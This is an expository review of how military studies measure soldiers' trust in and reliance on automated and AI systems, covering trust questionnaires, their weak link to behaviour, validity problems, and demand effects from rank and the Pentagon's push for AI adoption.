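# Measuring trust and appropriate reliance in military human-machine teaming studies

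## What trust and reliance mean, and what military studies try to measure

In military usage, human-machine teaming means people and partly autonomous machines sharing a task, such as flying a patrol, identifying a target or writing a plan. Armed forces that buy such machines want to know whether soldiers, pilots and staff officers will use them well, so researchers ask people how much they trust a system, watch what they do with its advice, and compare both with how well the system performs.

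Suppose a staff officer in a brigade headquarters asks a planning program for courses of action, the candidate plans that a military staff develops, compares and offers to its commander. The program returns three and recommends one, a river crossing at the northern of two bridges. The officer reads it and passes it up unchanged. An observer from a test team has to record whether the officer showed good judgement, but so far has seen only that the officer accepted the recommendation. The observer does not know whether the southern bridge was better, whether the officer checked the fuel figures with care, or whether the officer would have accepted a bad plan just as readily.

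### Trust as attitude, reliance as behaviour

A widely used vocabulary for such cases comes from Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as an attitude, specifically a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. If the officer could verify every line of the plan, or if nothing depended on it, the question of trust would not arise. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of measurement methods by Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), likewise holds that certainty and control replace trust when uncertainty and risk are absent. This is a problem for laboratory studies, where a participant may lose nothing by choosing badly.

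Reliance is the observable use of a system or its advice, regardless of how the person feels about it. It can take the form of delegation, when someone hands the machine a task unprompted, or compliance, when someone acts on its prompt or recommendation. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". In their account, which borrows a sequence from social psychology, beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes action if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust an automated aid but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect the choice. Conversely, the staff officer may doubt the program but still send its plan forward because the commander wants something in ten minutes.

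Researchers draw the line between trust and reliance in different places. Some define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention, while others apply the word to the vulnerable act itself. Under the second definition, the officer's acceptance is trust, and counting acceptances measures it. Separating trust from reliance lets a study detect officers who comply without trusting, as some probably do in an organisation that runs on orders.

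Reliance also comes in degrees. The officer might keep the northern bridge but rewrite the timetable. Lee and See acknowledge this, but treat reliance as on or off to keep their discussion manageable.

### When reliance is appropriate

Whether the officer did well depends on both the quality of the advice and the officer's response to it. Combining the two gives four outcomes.

| | The officer follows the advice | The officer rejects the advice |
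|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance: the staff gets a good plan | Under-reliance: the staff throws a good plan away |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error goes into the order | Appropriate reliance: the officer stops the error |

High use isn't good in itself, since a staff that follows all the machine's advice will also follow the wrong advice. The same is true of high trust if it leads people to accept every recommendation. If a headquarters reports that its officers accept nineteen recommendations in twenty, that figure doesn't show how many of the accepted recommendations were correct. To find out, researchers need ground truth, an independent record of which answer was correct.

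Even when ground truth is available, a single decision shows little about whether an officer relies on a machine appropriately. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice because one can tell the difference, but an officer who accepts everything also lands in the top left cell whenever the machine is right. Telling discernment from habit requires a series of cases that includes both good and bad advice. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, similarly warns that tests of whole human-machine teams cover too few of the conditions a system may face for a good outcome to prove much, so testers must also find out whether the team had valid reasons for its decision.

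Calibration, a related idea that applies to the attitude, is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how well the system performs. In Lee and See's terms, overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. They also define resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is how far that trust attaches to a particular function or component. An officer who knows that the planning program handles march timings well and fuel badly has more specific trust than a colleague who thinks it is "pretty good".

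Trust can be well calibrated on average even when reliance is poor. Suppose a program's plans are right in 80 cases out of 100, and an officer who knows this accepts 80 of them at random. On average, the officer accepts 64 right plans and 16 wrong ones, and only 4 of the 20 rejected plans are wrong. The officer therefore handles 68 cases correctly, while a colleague who accepted every plan would handle 80 correctly. The first officer's level of trust matches the program's record, but the officer cannot tell good plans from bad ones.

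Official usage sometimes blurs these terms. The Department of Defense test guidebook calls trust properly calibrated when a user's reliance matches the system's performance, which defines the attitude by the behaviour. Under that definition, an officer who distrusts a good program but uses it under orders would have properly calibrated trust. The meaning of "automation bias" also varies between documents. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses it for excessive trust, whereas the guidebook's glossary uses it for a consistent tendency to overestimate or to underestimate a system.

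### The systems under study

Alerting and target-identification aids signal to an operator that something is there, or identify it. Examples include cockpit warnings and the Patriot missile-defence system, which misidentified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile in 2003. Another is the software in Squad X, an experimental programme that condensed sensor data for infantry on handheld devices. Konaev and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on a false alert, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because no alert came. In an error of omission, the person treats the absence of an alert as advice. Ground truth is usually available, because the object on the radar either was a missile or was not.

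Relying on an autonomous vehicle mostly means delegating to it. Examples of such vehicles include unmanned trucks that follow a soldier-driven lead truck in a convoy, and drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Army has also studied armed four-legged robots. A soldier who sends out such a machine may have no recommendation to approve, and may decide only whether to launch it and, later, whether to take back control. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems whose designers have removed the operator or greatly reduced the operator's role. For those systems, it may be more useful to measure the reliance of the commander who authorises the mission.

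The newest military AI software drafts plans and staff papers. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system built courses of action. It also describes Agent Network, launched in June 2026, which continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders, leaving target selection to people. Language models have also reached ordinary staff work. In August 2026 the Pentagon put ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, on its GenAI.mil platform. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that personnel may use it with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. A drafted plan is much harder to score than an alert because it contains dozens of separate judgements. An officer may correct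 most of the bad ones and miss another, and two competent planners may disagree about which were wrong.

### Three kinds of validity

Construct validity concerns whether a measure captures what it is named after. This is a particular problem for trust, which nobody can observe directly. Kohn and colleagues describe trust as a latent variable that researchers must infer from answers, actions or bodily signals, and they warn that many instruments capture one facet of trust while their users report on "trust" as a whole. Defence testers faced a similar problem. Porter and Fealing (2022) report in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* that researchers had until recently been able to gauge trust only by observing reliance, and that the Institute for Defense Analyses developed a questionnaire to measure the attitude of trust separately from reliance.

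Internal validity is the extent to which a study can show that what the researchers changed caused the difference they saw. Suppose one staff uses the planning program with written explanations, another uses it without them, and the first staff catches more errors. The explanations may be the cause, but if the first staff also had more experienced planners, the researchers cannot tell. Rank can also threaten internal validity through demand effects, which are changes in answers or conduct caused by what participants think researchers or superiors want. For example, officers who know that a general sponsors the program may rate it favorably for that reason alone.

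External validity is how far a result holds for other people, settings and stakes. For military purposes, the most important setting is war. Preparing for a study can unintentionally weaken external validity. Richards and Arrington point out that at Nellis the vendor of one of the tools had cleaned and standardised the data before its software was applied to the problem, which is unlikely to happen at a headquarters under attack. The choice of participants can also weaken it, and the Department of Defense tells testers to judge training on representative users, not on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. The type of machine matters too. When Konaev and colleagues surveyed the field in 2021, much of the research still concerned conventional automation and rule-based expert systems, and most experiments took place under close laboratory control. They asked for more work under operational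 conditions. But in a field exercise, weather, fatigue and a free-thinking opponent all vary at once, which makes it harder to tell what caused any one decision.

### Who commissions the studies, and for which decisions

Defence ministries and the laboratories that work for them pay for much of this research. In the United States, the best-documented case here, they are motivated by the risks of both too little trust and too much. Konaev and colleagues argue that the first wastes time and leaves capable systems idle, and that the second leads people to rely on limited or untested ones. They also found that the word "trust" appeared in only 18 of the 789 research components on autonomy in the US research budget for fiscal year 2020, and in 11 of the 287 on AI. This count misses projects on reliability or explainability, which also bear on trust, but those mostly study the machine rather than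 the people using it. Konaev and colleagues attribute this imbalance partly to the difficulty of measuring trust.

The Pentagon's research and engineering office responded to the measurement problem in 2023 by founding the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Carnegie Mellon University (2024) stated in *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* that there were then no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust. The centre's task is to develop these standards so that the Pentagon can assess AI systems before fielding them. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on 'calibrated trust' in AI*, Kim Sablon, the official responsible, described a consortium open to industry, with a role for the test community.

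*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal that was assigned to develop measures of trust for AI-enabled weapons. The team gathered data from 114 soldiers at events ranging from a tabletop wargame to live fire, involving armed drones, armed quadrupeds and AI-enabled mission planning.

Several decisions depend on such data. Designers want to know which display or level of autonomy helps users judge the machine, and early testing can spare them expensive rework. Mezzacappa and colleagues ran their virtual trials partly to guide weapon development, and *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025) advises developers on preparing data. Acquisition officials have to decide whether a system is fit to field with the people who will operate it, and trainers need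 to know which of its errors those people miss. The data also matter for policy on how headquarters should work. Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to turn one headquarters into a testbed for smaller, AI-assisted staffs, and the safety of smaller staffs depends partly on whether the remaining officers still catch the machine's mistakes.

A sponsor's aim also affects what counts as success. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) announced its test frameworks as "aimed at building trust", although the framework for human users calls for testers to evaluate calibration. A rise in trust scores is a success if the aim is to build trust, but if the aim is calibration, it is a success only if users had trusted the system less than it deserved.

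### Kinds of evidence

Kohn and colleagues sort measures of trust into self-report, behaviour and physiology. Military researchers use all three, in settings that range from desks to battlefields. The questions they can answer depend on the measure and the setting.

| Evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires | How far do people report trusting the system? |
| Behavioural experiments | Do people follow its advice, and does the advice change their minds? |
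| Planted errors | Who catches a known mistake in the machine's output? |
| Graded plans | How good is the plan that person and machine produce together? |
| Physiological recording | What happens to attention, stress and workload during use? |
| Repeated measurement | Does trust keep pace as the system and its users change? |
| Crew and headquarters studies | Do members of a group check one another's reliance or copy it? |
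| Exercises | What do units do with the system in the field, short of combat? |
| Wartime records | What did people do when a mistake could kill? |

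## Trust questionnaires and how well they predict behaviour

Researchers usually measure a person's trust in a machine with a questionnaire. In a typical one, the user rates a dozen short statements about the system on a scale from 1 to 7. The method is inexpensive, works as well in a field tent as in a simulator, and asks about trust directly. It is much less certain that a high score predicts how the user will respond to the machine's next recommendation.

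### How researchers build and score a trust scale

The most widely used instrument is a 12-item checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) describes how they developed it. Jian and colleagues collected words that describe trust and distrust, and asked participants to rate how closely each word related to one or the other. Words that rated high for trust rated low for distrust, so the researchers treated the two as opposite ends of one dimension. They then grouped the words statistically and wrote 12 statements from the groups.

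Seven of the statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust answers by subtracting each from 8. If the staff officer with the planning program gives "deceptive" a 2, that answer counts as a 6. The score is the sum or the average of all 12 answers.

A scale also has to pass statistical checks, such as internal consistency, the extent to which answers to different items rise and fall together. Researchers usually report this as Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1. McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, obtained 0.94 for the Jian checklist. They also tested whether scores reflect a system's quality. In two studies, each with 270 American adults, participants read a short description of either a trustworthy or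 an untrustworthy AI application, such as a self-driving car. Average scores for the two versions differed by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, a very large effect.

In the same studies, statistical models that included trust scores explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in people's stated intention to use the application. This is weaker support than it seems, because participants never used any of the applications and answered the intention items, such as "I would follow the system's recommendation", minutes after the trust items. McGrath and colleagues caution that people do not always act on their intentions, and call for tests against actual behaviour.

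### The main instruments

Researchers distinguish trait trust, a person's general readiness to trust automation, from state trust, which is trust in a particular system at a particular time. They usually measure trait trust before a session and state trust during or after it.

| Instrument | Length and scale | Purpose | Typical item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian checklist | 12 items, 1 to 7 | State trust in one system | I am confident in the system |
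| Adapted Propensity to Trust in Technology Questionnaire | 6 items, 1 to 5 | Trait trust | I generally trust automated agents |
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI | 40 items, or 14 in the short form, 0 to 100 per cent | Trust in a robot | What percentage of the time will the robot function successfully? |
| Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) | 9 items, 1 to 7 | How well users think they understand a system, and how well they think it performs | I understand the limitations of the system |
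| Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS) | 3 items, 1 to 7 | Quick, repeated measurement of state trust | I can trust the AI assistant |

Kristin Schaefer designed the Trust Perception Scale-HRI for human-robot interaction. Its percentage format is useful for studying calibration because, if a soldier expects a robot to function successfully 90 per cent of the time, researchers can compare that figure with the robot's record. The Jian checklist uses a seven-point scale, and no score on it corresponds to 90 per cent reliability. It can therefore show that one soldier trusts a robot more than another does, but not whether either trusts it too much.

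TOAST comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses and has two groups of items, one on users' understanding of the system and one on its performance. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* identifies it as one of the few instruments whose designers tied it explicitly to a theoretical model of trust. A weakness of the understanding items is that they ask people to rate their own knowledge. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three comparisons of how much people said they knew about AI with how they scored on a test, and found almost no correlation (0.055). All three comparisons came from one research programme and concerned AI in general, but they are a reason to ask officers who say they know a program's limitations what those limitations are.

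McGrath and colleagues created the S-TIAS because the 12-item checklist takes too long when researchers want to measure trust repeatedly. They kept the three statements that best represented the whole checklist, one each on confidence, reliability and trust. In two further studies, the short form distinguished good from bad systems and predicted intentions about as well as the full one. Their research did not test the short form against behaviour either.

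### Wording, distrust and timing

The wording of the items can push scores upward. In 2019, Gutzwiller and colleagues raised the possibility that the Jian checklist has a positive bias. This could arise because the checklist has more trust items than distrust items. A tired soldier who marks 6 for every item scores 4.3, slightly above the neutral 4. On the S-TIAS, where all three statements are favourable, the same soldier scores 6.

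Reverse scoring can also raise the total. Few people may be willing to call software deceptive, even if they have a low opinion of it, and reverse scoring converts their refusal into a high trust score. In an Army Research Laboratory experiment with 20 participants, the trust items averaged 4.67 in one trial and the distrust items 2.42. Under the original scoring rule, these averages combine to 5.05.

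Wright and colleagues used that experiment as a test case for whether distrust is simply the absence of trust. After discarding forms that were incomplete, contradictory or had the same answer throughout, they first pooled 503 checklists from six of the laboratory's studies, in which people worked with an autonomous agent to identify targets and supervised a vehicle. They then used factor analysis, which identifies groups of items whose answers vary together. The five distrust items formed one group and the seven trust items another. The two groups were related, with a correlation of 0.56 after reverse scoring, but far from identical. The same division appeared when the researchers kept only one checklist from each of 91 participants. The last item, on familiarity with the system, fitted worst.

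In all four trials of the 20-person experiment, participants' trust scores fell as they perceived more errors by the agent. Distrust scores were significantly related to perceived errors in only one trial. Wright and colleagues therefore recommend scoring trust and distrust separately. The evidence is suggestive, but with only 20 people, two similar correlations can fall on either side of the significance threshold. McGrath and colleagues also found two groups of items, but could not rule out that reverse scoring had produced them. The distrust items are the negatively worded ones and come first on the form, so the grouping could reflect wording or position as easily as two separate attitudes.

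How a questionnaire is scored can change a study's findings. In one condition of the same experiment, participants had to fill in gaps in the agent's reasoning themselves. Their combined score was lower than in a condition where the agent filled them in (p below .01, meaning that a difference this large would arise less than 1 per cent of the time if there were no real effect). When Wright and colleagues scored the trust and distrust items separately, the drop in trust narrowly missed significance at the usual 5 per cent level, and distrust did not change significantly.

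Different trust scales may also measure different things. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared the Jian checklist with a scale by Chancey and colleagues and found that the two measured distinct constructs. Trust scores can also overlap with other opinions of a system. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people who rated an aid as more trustworthy also tended strongly to rate it as more usable. A pleasant interface might therefore raise a trust score even if the advice is no better.

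Researchers usually hand out a 12-item trust form at the end of a task, because filling it in earlier would interrupt the work. If a pilot loses confidence in the second minute and regains it in the fourth, the single score doesn't show the change. The score also reflects how trusting the pilot is in general. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), both the automation's reliability and people's general propensity to trust predicted their trust after 40 trials.

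Shorter questionnaires can be given more often and may lose little sensitivity. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two validated questionnaires with a single question in a COVID-19 triage scenario, and all three were equally sensitive to changes in trust. But even frequent ratings do not always follow a machine's performance. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had 80 online participants judge whether images were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other. Participants rated their trust every ten trials, and neither group's ratings changed significantly. Yet when the aid disagreed with their first answer, participants with the improving aid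 became somewhat more likely over time to switch to its answer, while those with the worsening aid became less likely to. The researchers suspect that participants had too little feedback to judge how well they were doing.

Most trust scales come from research on human colleagues or simpler automation. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025), a paper for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, starts from the concern that such scales may miss what is specific to teams of people and autonomous agents. For instance, a scale may include an item on whether a system is reliable but none on whether it signals its next action to its human partners.

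### The aeromedical laboratory study

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested the link between reported trust and behaviour in 17 Army aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*). Each aviator performed four tasks at once on a computer: monitoring systems, answering communications, tracking a target and managing resources. After training, they completed four trials of about five minutes each.

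Automation was available for every job. An aviator could switch it on unprompted (delegation) or after a prompt that appeared when performance dipped (compliance). Reliance was the total time the automation was on. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two of the trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two, in random order. The aviators filled in the propensity questionnaire before the trials and the Jian checklist after each one. They also rated their workload several times during each trial.

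Aviators who scored higher on the trait trust questionnaire also scored higher on the state trust questionnaire (p = .047). Neither score predicted how long they left the automation on (all p > .48), and neither predicted delegation or compliance (the lowest p-value was .386, for state trust and compliance).

The circumstances of the task predicted behaviour better. Across the 68 combinations of aviator and trial, aviators delegated resource management in 59, tracking in 51, communications in 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high, with workload ratings averaging 20.8 when they followed prompts and 15.9 when they did not. Automation also tended to stay on longer when they had switched it on unprompted. Longer use of the automation was associated with better performance, but not with lower reported workload.

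Programmed reliability made no significant difference to use. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators regarded both levels as good enough. They may also have had little chance to notice the difference in five-minute trials with four jobs to do. The researchers did not report a comparison of checklist scores after the 70 and 90 per cent trials, which would have helped settle this.

Ranes and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between belief and behaviour, and that questionnaires alone cannot predict whether aviators will use automation. The second conclusion is reasonable, but a sample of 17 cannot show that trust and use are unrelated. In a simple comparison of 17 people, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of that size would find no significant correlation about four times in five. The repeated trials add some information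 about changes within each aviator, but they don't increase the number of aviators. The one significant link between the questionnaires is also fragile, since its p-value of .047 is just below the usual threshold of .05.

The design may also have weakened the relation. The checklist covered the system as a whole, while the aviators made a separate choice for each job. Someone who trusted the automation with tracking but not with radio calls could not record that difference. The aviators filled in the checklist after each trial, so their answers came after the behaviour they were supposed to predict. The stakes were also low, because a wrong choice meant losing points in a simulation. Even a strong correlation would not have shown whether the aviators relied on the automation appropriately.

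### Reported trust and use across studies

Larger bodies of evidence also point to a weak link between trust and use. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both, and describe the average correlation across people as "quite low". In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, they found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. An earlier meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), covers what makes people trust automation, so it does not show whether people who trust automation use it more.

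In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked students to use advice from an imperfect aid to steer a simulated ship away from collisions. In the first experiment, with 72 students, the correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for about a fifth of the differences in compliance. In the second, with 56 students, the correlation was 0.59 in one group and 0.67 in the other. Pharmer and colleagues call these values relatively low, but they report that the average in Patton and Wickens's review was far lower. The correlations in the two experiments may be on the high side because the students rated their trust at the end of the session, when they could remember how often they had followed the aid, and the next question asked them how often they had followed it.

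Measuring trust first and behaviour later is a harder test of a questionnaire. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* did this with an alarm system that marked items as safe or suspicious. Trust ratings from the training block correlated at 0.31 with how much participants later relied on the system's "let pass" signals, but did not correlate significantly with how often they acted on its alarms. A single trust score may therefore predict one kind of use but not another.

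How well trust ratings predict reliance also depends on the type of trust measured. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of conversational AI, trust in the system's competence was the only dimension of trust that predicted reliance, and its effect was small. Pooling participants from different conditions can produce a misleading correlation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust ratings and agreement with the AI's advice across all participants, but negative correlations within each of the three explanation conditions.

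The link is weak partly because the same circumstance can affect trust and use differently. The aviators accepted more prompts when they were busier. But when Pearson (2016) had 126 participants choose routes for a simulated military convoy, trust in the automated aid fell as workload rose. A busy operator may follow a machine while trusting it less, because checking takes time. Explanations can also raise trust without changing use. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an explanation of how an aid worked raised average trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale, but compliance did not differ significantly (86 per cent without the explanation and 88 per cent with it). A programme office that measured success by trust scores would have concluded that the explanation had changed how people used the aid.

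Some evidence, however, does link reported trust to behaviour. Hartzler, a researcher working with the Air Force Research Laboratory, used a new measure that let people report their trust in real time, and found that behaviour indicating high trust was more common when they reported high trust. If other studies confirm this, part of the gap between reported trust and behaviour may arise because researchers ask people about their trust too late.

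### The case for keeping questionnaires

A weak correlation with use is a serious fault in a questionnaire meant to predict use, but less of one if the purpose is to find out what people believe about a machine. Patton and Wickens's finding on reliability suggests that people's ratings change more than their behaviour does when a machine improves. That sensitivity makes questionnaires valuable for studying calibration.

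Questionnaires can also distinguish between different reasons for the same behaviour. Two aviators may leave the tracking automation on for four minutes, one because it seems dependable and the other because there is no time to track by hand. If the workload then drops, the second aviator may turn it off. Only questionnaire or interview answers would give the test team reason to expect this, because the log records the same four minutes for both.

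Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI but expressed little trust in it, and in interviews they complained about invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. Usage records alone would have suggested that they were satisfied. Similar complaints about a military system would help designers decide what to fix and help trainers see which errors users already expect, but only if users feel free to make them.

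A 2023 review by Ranes and colleagues rated behavioural measures highest for aeromedical work, but still recommended questionnaires before a mission or immediately after it. When a pilot never switches an aid on, the log contains no use to analyse, and answers given before the flight can help explain why.

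## How rank, policy and official enthusiasm affect reported trust

A soldier's answers to a trust questionnaire may reflect more than the soldier's view of the machine. For example, a staff officer rating a planning program may know that the colonel likes it, that the test team hopes its new display will do well, and that the head of the department wants everyone to use AI every day. If this knowledge changes the officer's ratings, the change is called a demand effect.

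Researchers often use "demand effects" narrowly, to mean participants' efforts to confirm an experiment's hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, distinguish these efforts from Hawthorne effects, in which people behave differently because they are being observed, and from social desirability bias, in which they give the answer that sounds respectable. A soldier in a trial could be subject to all three at once. The choice of remedy depends more on whom the soldier is trying to satisfy than on which of these labels applies.

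### Researchers, superiors and the institution

Soldiers may report more trust in a system to please the researchers. If they use an old display in the morning and a new one in the afternoon, they can guess which one the test team built. Giving each soldier only one display makes the comparison harder to spot.

Superiors can influence answers even when the researchers have no hypothesis. A captain who puts their name on the form may wonder whether the battalion commander will read it. Leaving names off the form helps with this problem, but concealing the study's purpose does not.

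If an armed force has announced that its members must adopt AI, participants start a study knowing that their institution would welcome high trust ratings. Anonymity removes only part of this pressure, because a low average score could still reflect badly on the unit. The announcement reaches everyone, so researchers have no comparison group that hasn't heard it.

### The American push for adoption

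The launch of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform, shows this institutional pressure in the United States. On 9 December 2025, a pop-up on Pentagon computers invited staff to try the platform. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, the pop-up read "I want YOU to use AI". Some staff suspected a security test or a hack. Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, an official news story, reports that posters and an email from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth resolved those doubts. Hegseth wrote that he expected every member of the department to start using the tool immediately, and that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". When ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform in 2026, the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quoted the same instruction.

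Three memoranda followed on 9 January 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary for contractors, describes them as an "AI-first" agenda to be pursued at wartime speed. The Department of War (2026) addressed its strategy memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders and combatant commanders, whose subordinates may be asked to rate AI systems. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Pentagon mandated use of GenAI.mil and set up a task force that places technical experts in operational units to speed its adoption.

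The number of GenAI.mil users grew quickly. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) put it at 1.5 million in June, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million in early July. These figures do not show how many users trust the platform, since their employer had told them to log in.

Some officials want to increase trust as well as use. MeriTalk reports that Joe Chapa, the Air Force's director of innovation, called for building trust through leadership, culture and risk management rather than through technical transparency alone. This may be sensible management, but it makes trust harder to measure. If trust scores rise after a commander praises a system, researchers can't tell from the questionnaire whether soldiers trust the system more or are giving the score they think the commander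 wants.

### Evidence from health surveys and official reports

No published experiment appears to have measured demand effects in a military study of trust in AI. To measure them, researchers would give soldiers the same system and questionnaire, and randomly vary whether their commander would see their names or whether the briefing praised the system. Until someone does this, estimates have to come from neighbouring fields.

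The best data on how people answer when superiors or officials can identify them come from military health screening. American soldiers returning from Iraq or Afghanistan complete a health assessment under their own names. In 2008 Warner and colleagues compared answers on this form from soldiers in one infantry brigade with answers to an anonymous survey given at the same time. Of the 3,502 soldiers screened, the researchers invited 2,500 to take the anonymous survey, and 1,712 completed it. Reports of depression, post-traumatic stress disorder, suicidal thoughts and interest in receiving care were two to four times as common on the anonymous survey. Among soldiers who screened positive for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, 20.3 per cent said they were uncomfortable answering honestly on the routine assessment.

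The gap between identified and anonymous answers varied by question. Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* reports that 1.2 per cent of soldiers admitted to suicidal thoughts on the identified form and 4.7 per cent on the anonymous one, almost four times as many. For worries about conflict with a spouse or relatives, the figures were 5.4 and 8.6 per cent, a ratio of only 1.6. Admitting a low opinion of a planning program is surely less dangerous to a career than admitting suicidal thoughts, so names probably affect trust ratings less than they affected answers about suicidal thoughts. The comparison is also limited because nearly a third of the invited soldiers declined the anonymous survey and may have differed from those who took it.

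In *Lying to Ourselves*, a study of official reporting in the US Army, Wong and Gerras (2015) discussed with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, how they dealt with more requirements than they could meet. A 2002 Army War College study had counted 297 days of mandatory training for company commanders, who had 256 days available. Since units could rarely report that they had failed to comply, officers reported compliance anyway. One captain described squads in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times so that all nine members had a certificate. Another officer said of a travel-safety form that soldiers must complete before leave, "You know what answers the survey wants."

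A colonel recalled that readiness ratings of partner forces were poor when an American unit arrived and had improved by the time it was ready to leave. Wong and Gerras conclude that such ratings followed the American unit's deployment schedule more than the partner's ability. Ratings of a new AI system could likewise follow the schedule of the programme funding it.

These discussions can't show how common false reports are, because the researchers did not draw a random sample or check reports against records. They also concern statements of fact, such as whether training took place, whereas a trust form asks about an attitude, which no record could contradict. Their relevance depends on how soldiers see the form. An officer who regards it as one more requirement may fill it in without thinking about the machine.

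### Experiments that create demand effects on purpose

The strongest evidence against these worries comes from experiments in which researchers tell participants the hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known political science experiments in online surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. One tested whether people prefer a news story when it comes from an outlet friendly to their party. Mummolo and Peterson told only some respondents the hypothesis, then compared the size of the experimental effect between the two groups. On average, knowing the hypothesis made no detectable difference. In some of the surveys, they also offered a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. The bonus sometimes changed the results, but not on average across the experiments.

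De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, found that participants changed their behaviour in response to cues about what the researchers wanted. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. Some participants read a weak cue saying that the researchers expected people given these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. Others read a strong cue saying that they would "do us a favor" by doing more, or less. Average responses differed by 0.13 standard deviations between groups given opposite weak cues, and by 0.6 between groups given opposite strong cues. In one task that paid for effort, the researchers estimated that pleasing them was worth as much to participants as a 20 per cent rise in pay.

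The gap in trust that McGrath and colleagues found between good and bad AI applications was far larger than even strong cues usually produce, but cues could much more easily explain a gap of 0.3 standard deviations between two versions of a display. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tried to overturn known results by giving the two groups being compared strong cues in opposite directions. They failed to eliminate or reverse any of three directional effects, whether they used students or online workers. But in the larger online samples, the cues created a difference where none should have existed. This kind of error is the main risk for a test team that badly wants a new feature to raise trust.

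De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review this literature in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. That is reasonable for anonymous experiments with strangers, but there are several obstacles to applying it to soldiers.

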